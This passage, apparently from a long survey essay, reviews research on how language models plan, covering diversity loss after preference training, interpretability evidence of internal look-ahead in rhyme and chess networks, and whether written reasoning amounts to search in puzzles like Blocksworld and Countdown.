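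However, the test questions specified which two facts to connect. A planner has to notice on its own that two pieces of knowledge belong together, and someone who knows a thousand tricks has about half a million pairs to consider. Inventing something may consist mostly of making that connection. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover what they call "skill discovery".

### How later training narrows the choice

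The arguments about perfect prediction apply to base models, but most people use models that have had further training. Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model's outputs are less varied than the outputs it is supposed to match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to cause it. Outputs were too uniform or too varied depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in either case.

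*Preference optimization* has a more consistent effect. People or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu traced the loss of variety to this stage. After it, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. Some of that agreement is good, since those questions have correct answers. The same tendency would do more harm in planning, where several good answers usually exist.

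One cause seems to be the taste of the people who do the comparing. The 2025 paper that introduced a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling reported that, among equally correct answers, annotators tend to prefer those to which a base model gives a higher probability. This preference for the familiar is known as *typicality bias*. A common form of preference optimization shows what it does to a model. The training looks for answers with a high reward r while staying close to the starting model m, and its ideal result is

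π(y | x) ∝ m(y | x) × exp(r(y, x) / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point, and "∝" means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to 1. Now suppose the reward is the real quality of the answer, u(y, x), plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log m(y | x). The result becomes

π(y | x) ∝ m(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y, x) / β)

The exponent on m has the same effect as a low temperature. If α equals β, three equally good answers with starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. The model favors the conventional answer more strongly even though it is no better than the others. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how some developers try to counteract this by keeping good but rare answers in the training data or explicitly rewarding novelty.

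Models lose even more variety when asked to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should be equally likely. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the right probabilities. For some prompts, the top option's score was more than 14 points ahead of the next option's, which makes it over a million times as likely at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2. The paper attributes this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

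It seems that pretraining mainly determines which plans are common, and that later training can make those plans much more common than they are among people. This need not remove the rare ones. Verbalized Sampling is meant to bring them back by asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, then drawing one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee.

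Asking for a long list may work as well as Verbalized Sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when plainly asked for up to 100 answers, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With up to 1,000 answers, the figures were 94.1% and 92.0%. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of the range of plans a model can propose. Programs such as PlanSearch, which has a model collect ideas about a programming problem before it writes any code, are designed to use that range.

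### Similar to each other, or to people?

Similar answers from many models don't alone show that the models have all learned to answer like people. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gathered 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models each answer 100 of them 50 times. They turned every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where the maximum, 1, means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

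In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned what these numbers mean. Answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they may score as quite similar even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, and 20 to 32% of them were above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. This leaves some real convergence, but much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, would suggest.

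Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. Of the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models, 90.2% did. The models may have collapsed onto one idea, or they may be reflecting how people write, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Distinguishing the two would require human answers to the same request, which neither study has. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

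Even with good human data, we would need to compare both how typical a model's answers are and how varied they are. Suppose 40% of people would choose the river and a model chooses it 80% of the time. Each of the model's answers is more likely to be human-typical than a random person's answer, but as a group its answers are much less varied than people's. Two people would both choose the river 16% of the time, and two such models would do so 64% of the time. This concentration might reassure someone who worries about a model proposing an exotic plan, but it should worry someone who hopes that many copies of a model will explore different approaches to a problem.

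Rewording the request makes models repeat their most common idea somewhat less often. Across 12 topics, the most effective phrasings, such as asking the model to be a poet known for startling images, reduced that idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, however, so the models may mostly have switched to other ideas they already used.

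Models can also produce similar text for reasons that have little to do with people. Jiang and colleagues mention that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* adopts a definition of "slop" as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human writing, including favourite character names, sensory clichés and formulaic constructions. If many models give the heroine the same name for this reason, the trait they share is one that sets them apart from human novelists.

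Games make it easier to compare models directly with people. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues studied repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026). According to The Batch's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms (and Hallucinates), Kimi K2.6 Leads Open LLMs* (2026), four models played 300-round games against 15 programmed opponents that people had also played in earlier research. AlphaEvolve, an automated system, then developed short programs to predict each model's next move, and another to predict the people's.

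The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 were almost interchangeable. Each scored 0.506 or 0.507 at predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, while the program for people scored 0.476 and the one for GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.403. Judging by the code, this may be because the programs for the three similar models count what an opponent tends to play after each sequence of one or two moves, while the other two programs count only single moves. So three models from two companies resembled one another more than they resembled people, and their strategy was more sophisticated than people's.

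The strategy is still a familiar one, though. Many people would suggest watching for patterns in an opponent's last two moves, but few could keep exact counts for all nine two-move sequences over 300 rounds. Like the chess networks, the models may do better by carrying it out more consistently than people can. Their training also went well beyond pretraining, so we can't infer from their play what imitation alone would have produced.

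## Can a model plan inside the network before it writes?

AlphaEvolve's programs matched the models' moves in rock-paper-scissors, but different calculations can produce the same moves, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a model compares plans before it writes.

Each layer of a transformer turns a token's *hidden state*, a list of numbers, into a new one, partly by using *attention heads* to copy information from earlier tokens. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Ma and Rui (2026) tested for planning in *Where's the Plan?*, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state.

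### Why depth limits a search

The steps of a tree search depend on one another. A chess program has to pick a possible move before it can list the replies, and it has to evaluate the positions at the end of each line before it can compare the moves at the start. With 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are 27,000 possible lines of three moves and almost 22 billion of seven, counting each player's turn as one move. A network layer can do many calculations at once, but the number of layers limits how many can follow one another, and that number stays the same for hard positions.

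Writing more tokens doesn't remove this limit by itself. When the network processes a later token, layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 50 computed. A result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as a token the model has written. A long search therefore has to go through text, as it may in written reasoning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's the plan?* that a language model could plan internally in a simple, rough way, as people do when they prepare the end of a sentence while saying the beginning. They are answering the objection that a system that spends constant time on each token can't reason in a principled way on its own, which leads some critics to conclude that language models can't plan internally at all. The objection does seem right about exhaustive search, because a fixed amount of computation can't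 cover a tree that keeps growing. But a network with dozens of layers has room to follow a few promising lines for a few moves. It can also learn the results of earlier searches, as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

### Two ways to look for a plan

*Probing* tests whether a model's hidden states contain particular information, such as which word the model will write eight tokens later. Researchers record the hidden states and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict that word from them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present, but the model hasn't necessarily planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output a long way ahead, although the task requires no planning.

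An *intervention* changes the hidden states while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. Researchers can set some of the numbers to zero, or replace them with numbers recorded on a different input, which is called *activation patching*. They can also add a *steering vector*. To move a poem from words that rhyme with "sick" to words that rhyme with "pain", Maar and colleagues computed

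v = 1.5 × (average hidden state for "pain" lines − average hidden state for "sick" lines)

and added v to the hidden state of a single token near the end of the poem's first line.

If you see a cool bag in a friend's car on errand day, you can predict a stop at the fishmonger. To learn whether the bag affects the stop, you have to take it out and see where your friend drives. Interventions on a model can mislead too, because changing its internal numbers too much makes it write nonsense, and then it's hard to tell what those numbers normally do.

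### Grandmaster chess from a learned mapping

Much of the earlier evidence comes from games, where a program can check whether a plan is good. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a network can reproduce the results of a search. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16, which does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

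To play, a small program runs the network on each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. In fast games against people on Lichess, the system reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which requires a sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, solved 95.6% with a tree search of 400 simulations per move. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

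The network learned from positions that people had reached, but it amortized an engine's search instead of learning the moves people played. The chess networks that learned from human moves also produced each move from a learned mapping, but they only reached a rating of about 1,500. Whether an amortized planner is human-typical therefore depends on whose solutions it learned from. Chess masters who reviewed the Stockfish-trained system's games found that it often gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. They also thought it preferred moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even if those moves weren't objectively the best.

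Choosing the best-scored move is an explicit search one move deep, though Ruoss and colleagues describe the system as playing without explicit search because it does not examine the opponent's replies. They also trained networks to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, without scoring the alternatives. Among small networks, this version solved 66% of the puzzles, while the move-scoring version solved 83%. Part of the difference came from the amount of data, because a game yields about 30 times as many scored moves as best moves. With equal amounts of data, the direct version was still about 250 rating points weaker, perhaps because it had not learned how good the other moves were.

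You would expect some of the system's weaknesses in a player that doesn't look ahead. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, and it lost most of its lost games to them through a single tactical blunder. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn and never finish the game, so the team used Stockfish at such moments. A smaller version's rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539 when the pieces on the back row started in a shuffled order.

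Among small networks of equal size, puzzle accuracy rose from 41% with 4 layers to 80% with 8, then levelled off at 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. If the network searched layer by layer, one might expect 32 layers to look further ahead than 16 and play better. However, the deeper networks also had narrower layers, so the plateau is only weak evidence against such a search.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

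Strong moves alone don't show whether a network looks ahead. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a network developed for the open-source program Leela Chess Zero finds grandmaster Nigel Short's famous king walk. The network could have calculated where the king was going, or it could have just rated each step highly when it came up.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used activation patching to tell these apart in an earlier Leela network. They chose puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves, and made a slightly altered copy of each. The network keeps a separate hidden state for each square of the board, so they could take one square's hidden state at one layer from the altered copy and insert it while the network worked on the original. They then measured how much this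 lowered the probability the network gave to the correct first move.

Patching any of three squares had a much larger effect than patching any other: the square that differed between the two versions, the destination of the first move, as expected, and the destination of the third move, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. So information about a move two turns away influenced the choice of the current one. Jenner and colleagues found no similar effect for the opponent's reply, and they don't know why.

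A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found signs that the network also looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the limit of its look-ahead. It also reports that the network can consider more than one line of play, though the importance of later moves varied a lot between sets of puzzles. There are billions of possible seven-move lines, so the network can follow only a tiny fraction of them.

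Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes "learned priors" that override look-ahead in a chess network. This is like a person calculating that a sacrifice wins and then playing the usual move out of habit.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck in a corner for good. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) of a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues found internal states that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. The training was "model-free", meaning the network was not given a simulator of the game to plan with. If representations of a plan can develop under these conditions, they might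 develop in a language model too.

### Rabbit, habit and green

The best-known evidence from a language model is a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhymes. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing sensible words until the line was nearly over and only then finding one that rhymed, or it could have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it.

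To see which it was, the team translated the network's activity into *features*, patterns that each ideally stand for one concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two words that could end the line, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

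When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed along with it. The team could also insert features for a word that didn't rhyme. Inserting "green" changed a line in a poem that began with moonlight from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, intervening had an effect only at the line break.

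Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define planning by two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" immediately and write it two tokens later, but this isn't backward planning, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was. Haiku's couplet meets both conditions, since the planned word changed the rest of the line.

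Even so, Anthropic found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. The method may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write without planning. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no sign that it had planned the ending. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select it. The two models' lines are about equally good, and nobody could tell from reading them which model had planned its line.

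### Does the plan cause the rhyme?

Larger models seem to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family on sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one. In one example, there were 5 dogs and 4 left, so the model should write "is" before "1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could work out the answer and still write "there are 1 dog". When the choice was between "a" and "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The middle-sized models made more mistakes, but when Hanna and Ameisen raised the features for the coming noun to five times their usual strength, these models wrote "an" far more often.

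Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Steering it at the end of the first line changed its rhyme to a chosen new sound about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. But the new words in the middle of the line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old words had. The exceptions were mostly short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was sometimes active a few words early.

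Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found signs of planning in all of them. Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the sound "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word without telling it that the line came from a poem. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen's test left the first line in view, which may explain part of the disagreement, because a model that can still see the first line depends less on clues in the second.

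It also matters where researchers intervene. Steering worked in all 23 models at the last word of the first line, but changing the hidden state of "wing" is much like changing the word itself. A model that attends back to "wing" when it generates the rhyme would respond to the change even if it hadn't chosen "sing" in advance. The line break is a better test because it has no sound of its own, so the network must have worked out or copied any information about the rhyme there.

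Ma and Rui compared the line break and the rhyme word in three families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their probes could predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, and in each family the signal was strongest in the largest model. They then patched in hidden states from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching the line break switched the output to the new rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the most effective layer. In every other model it did almost nothing, though patching the rhyme word worked well in all but the smallest. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore seem to use the rhyme word instead, even though probes could read the rhyme at the line break.

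In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Patching only what these heads carried redirected the rhyme 57% of the time. These percentages are rough, because the experiment used only five pairs of couplets and the success rate at the line break ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much clearer. Maar and colleagues found a similar difference, in that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

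This casts doubt on many earlier claims about hidden plans, because a probe can find a plan-like signal that the model never uses. It also shows that size isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

### How far ahead do models plan?

A rhyme is an unusually clear target. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate with each additional token ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from how common each word is. In a typical paragraph, then, a model doesn't seem to have the exact words ready a whole sentence early. It might still represent a topic or an argument in advance, which a probe for single words wouldn't detect.

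How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task, as Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found with small models they had trained themselves. They compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. The measure, *mutual information*, is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

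where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if knowing A says nothing about B. When the models continued strings from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's hidden states held about later outputs dropped to about a fifth within ten tokens.

The result was different when the task was to find a route through a network of numbered points. The prompt listed the links in random order, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. Before it wrote anything, its hidden states held more information about the second stop than about the first, which could mean that it works backwards from the destination. On longer routes, the information about later steps didn't fade steadily as it had in the grammar.

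*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) suggests that a model's plan may change as it writes. Yan and colleagues asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for a series of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Hidden states predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones, but later in the series, predictions eight tokens ahead became far more accurate, and in one model almost perfect. Yan and colleagues think that a prompt written by a person leaves a model unsure how to continue, and that it settles on a plan once it has enough of its own text to go on. But the models always chose the most likely token, which tends to produce repetitive text, and repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model has no plan. An intervention could distinguish between the two explanations.

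### Several options, but is there a comparison?

Explicit search requires options to compare, so having a goal isn't enough. A network can hold two options at once, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit." Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested for this in their route-finding task by giving each puzzle two correct paths that shared no intermediate stops, and an incorrect decoy. On short routes, the hidden states held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path that the model didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio fell to about 1.5, and the model found a correct path only 60% of the time.

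So the networks represent options that they don't use. But the two correct paths were equally long and equally good, so no measurement on this task could have shown the model comparing their value. The study also included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the unused path affected the answer.

Programming tasks allow a closer look at a model's competing options, because running the code can show which one is better. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve, using the version trained to follow instructions. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and couldn't classify the rest. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item. It wrote a comma after the list's name because it was preparing to add the instruction to sort by the second item. When the researchers suppressed the features for that instruction,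 the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

In another task, the model needed a formula for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and features for the "2" were active long before the model wrote it. The base version of Gemma-2-2B had those features too, but it also had features for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

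The base model therefore had a working plan and a faulty one, and it followed the faulty one. It may have compared them and judged badly. A simpler explanation is that each plan had acquired a strength in training and the model followed the stronger one, in which case it was sampling between plans much as it samples between words. The further training to follow instructions seems to have changed which plan was stronger, and the results can be explained without assuming that the model worked out which formula was correct. Planning inside the network is compatible with human-typical plans, since the tetrahedral formula is in many textbooks and human poets often choose the rhyme before they write the line.

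To show that a network compares options by value, researchers would have to leave both options in place, change only how good one appears to the network, and see the choice reverse. This would be easy in the chess system that learned from Stockfish, because the network outputs the values and a separate program makes the choice. None of the language-model experiments described here included this test. Researchers found goals that shape the words leading up to them, sometimes several at once, but no step that compares them.

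The models in these experiments were also far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and most signs of planning increased with model size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", it is penalized slightly for that token, but the training text then supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. A model that learns from its own attempts must continue from its own mistakes, so reinforcement learning may put more pressure on it to plan ahead.

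## Is a model's written reasoning a search?

A search that is too long for one forward pass has to go through text, and reasoning models write a lot of it. For example, a model asked to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with ordinary arithmetic might try several openings, go back to 74 − 44 = 30, compute 36 − 24 = 12, and then find that 30 − 12 = 18. This looks like explicit search. A reader can check whether the model wrote down several candidates, followed them and compared the results, but not whether the comparison determined its choice. The model could write out a careful comparison and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

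### Recipes for stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known critic of the idea that language models plan. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he argued that the models perform "universal approximate retrieval", producing something close to what they have seen without working out whether it is correct. Much of the evidence came from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the tasks, while *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) gives a human success rate of about 78%.

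Kambhampati's team then renamed the actions and objects, which leaves the logic of the puzzle unchanged. Ordinary planning programs solve the renamed version just as easily, but GPT-4's score collapsed. Kambhampati compared this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested reasoning when it was first asked but now mostly shows who has practised interview questions. He also distinguishes knowing the usual steps of a plan from assembling them so that they don't interfere with one another. A chatbot's wedding plan, for example, can look complete because nobody has tried to carry it out.

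Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks from eight kinds of planning problem. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a widely used earlier test. The models also attempted versions of the tasks in which random strings replaced all the names, and a program checked every plan.

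| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning search program | 234 | 234 |

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of tasks on average across four older task sets, two of them disguised.

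Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types when their names were disguised. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved 134 of those tasks with disguised names, compared with 141 with the normal names. Familiar names therefore can't explain most of its success.

Names still matter for some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms that describe a Blocksworld position, and the share of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The extra failures came from actions that were badly written or that the rules didn't allow. This suggests the model had trouble applying the rules under their new names, which is a different problem from being unable to compare plans.

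A high score doesn't show that a model searches, though. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks. This always works, moves each block at most twice, and requires no comparison of alternatives. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise treats a Blocksworld problem as a series of smaller path-following problems, which a model could work through one at a time. The model has learned a method that people worked out long ago and applies it to a new case. This isn't explicit search, but "retrieval" is also a poor description, because carrying out the method over hundreds of blocks takes careful record-keeping.

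### Learning to search in text

The Countdown puzzle with 74, 24, 36 and 44 comes from *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model can learn to search from written records of searches. The researchers wrote 12 simple search strategies and recorded every step as text, including the dead ends. One record for this puzzle lists five possible first steps and explores what could follow each of them before returning to 30 and 12. A clean solution has three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

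The team trained one small model on 500,000 of these searches and another on 500,000 clean solutions. The model trained on searches solved 51% of new puzzles, compared with 26% for the other, even though 43% of the searches in its training data had failed. Its written searches contain candidates and their results, and its answer is whichever path reaches the target, so the answer depends on the search. The software still samples every token, so a model can search by sampling text that carries out the search.

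Further training on its own successes helped the model solve about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 strategies had solved. The strategies were deliberately simple, so solving puzzles they missed is a modest achievement. By the paper's count, four numbers allow only 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences of operations, and a program that tried them all would have found every solution.

Most models don't train on the records of search programs, but they do train on text in which people write down parts of their own searches, as when a mathematician explains why an approach won't work. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four search habits in models' reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models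 on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. The Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and the Llama model about 30%. Qwen had shown more of the habits before this training, especially checking and backtracking.

When the researchers first trained Llama on examples that displayed the habits, it matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. This worked equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, but examples of placeholder text of the same length didn't help. Llama also caught up after extra training on mathematical web pages chosen and rewritten to emphasise the habits. A model can therefore learn the habits of searching from text similar to what people write. Its results need not be human-typical even though its method would be, because enough ordinary trial and error can find a solution that hardly anyone would have proposed.

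Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. Sel and colleagues gave models worked examples of making 24 from four numbers, with the dead ends left in, and the models solved 71% of new puzzles. With ordinary step-by-step examples and a vote over ten answers, they solved 9%. When the researchers replaced the sensible exploration in the examples with random steps and kept only the successful ending, the models still solved 70%.

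### Going round in circles

Backtracking occasionally is easier than keeping track of everything one has tried. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, gave models eight kinds of problem with known solution procedures and checked their reasoning step by step. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it answered 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another switched about 90 times between two failed ideas until it ran out of tokens. In other problems, models skipped options or returned to the wrong earlier step.

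Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to show why this matters more on harder problems. Imagine a tree with d two-way decisions and m correct endings. If q is the probability that the model does not overlook a needed branch at a given decision, then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q at 90% and ten correct endings, success is almost certain at a depth of 5. The chance of success falls to 77% at a depth of 20 and to 6% at a depth of 50. A model that does well on short puzzles may therefore fail badly on long ones.

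Lu and colleagues call a search systematic only if every step is valid and necessary and the search reaches a solution. This standard is useful for small puzzles but too strict as a definition of search. AlphaGo's tree search revisits the same moves many times and leaves most of the tree unexplored, yet it compares options and uses the comparison to choose its move. Wandering makes a search inefficient, but it doesn't by itself rule out that a search is taking place.

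A more troubling problem is that what a model writes may not match what it does. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces. But when models wrote of a stronger intention to explore, the choices that followed were no rarer or more novel, and they covered only slightly more new ground.

### Text about the wrong maze

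Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the reasoning text has to make sense at all. They trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the route. The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the square with the lowest value of

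f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach square n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. For some models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so the text before each route described a search through a different maze. These models found correct routes about as often as those with the right records, and they did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

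A record of a search through one maze doesn't show the way through another, so the models trained on swapped records must have worked out the routes in their forward passes, without a search in the text. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) adds that accuracy dropped when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. It suggests that a consistent pattern in the text may help a model more than the text's meaning does. On this view, reasoning text is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person could follow it.

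Placeholder text didn't help Llama at Countdown, however, so a consistent pattern isn't always enough. The maze experiment shows that a model can do without meaningful search text, but other models may still need it, depending on the task. A network trained only on mazes may learn to solve them directly, as the chess network learned Stockfish's evaluations. In *Stream of Search*, by contrast, the answer is a path within the written search, so a search using another problem's numbers would not contain it.

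### Turning reasoning into trees

Chen and colleagues tested this with four-in-a-row, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to line up four pieces wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to rely on remembered games. In the tournament, each of 27 models played every other model four times, for a total of 1,404 games. Full reasoning was available for only 14 models, which produced 9,696 usable traces. The others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provided summaries.

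GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree. If a model wrote that it could play in the middle and that its opponent might answer on the left, the tree got a branch for the first move, with the reply below it. A person did the same for 140 traces. The two sets of trees had a similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical. 75% of the pairs matched exactly, and most of the mismatches were small. GPT-5 also did not tend to leave out deeper moves, which would have made the models look more short-sighted than they were.

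Models with larger trees tended to win more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. The tree's breadth, meaning the number of first moves a model considered, predicted who won. Once the researchers accounted for breadth, the tree's depth didn't improve the prediction.

The deepest line in a trace averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, depending on the model and counting each player's turn as one move. Earlier research on the same game estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with better players looking further. The comparison is rough because researchers can't observe human planning directly. They usually infer it by fitting a computational model to people's choices, as Kuperwajs and colleagues explain. A trace shows only what the language model wrote, and the network may look further ahead without writing it down, as the Leela chess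 network does.

### Which rule predicts the move?

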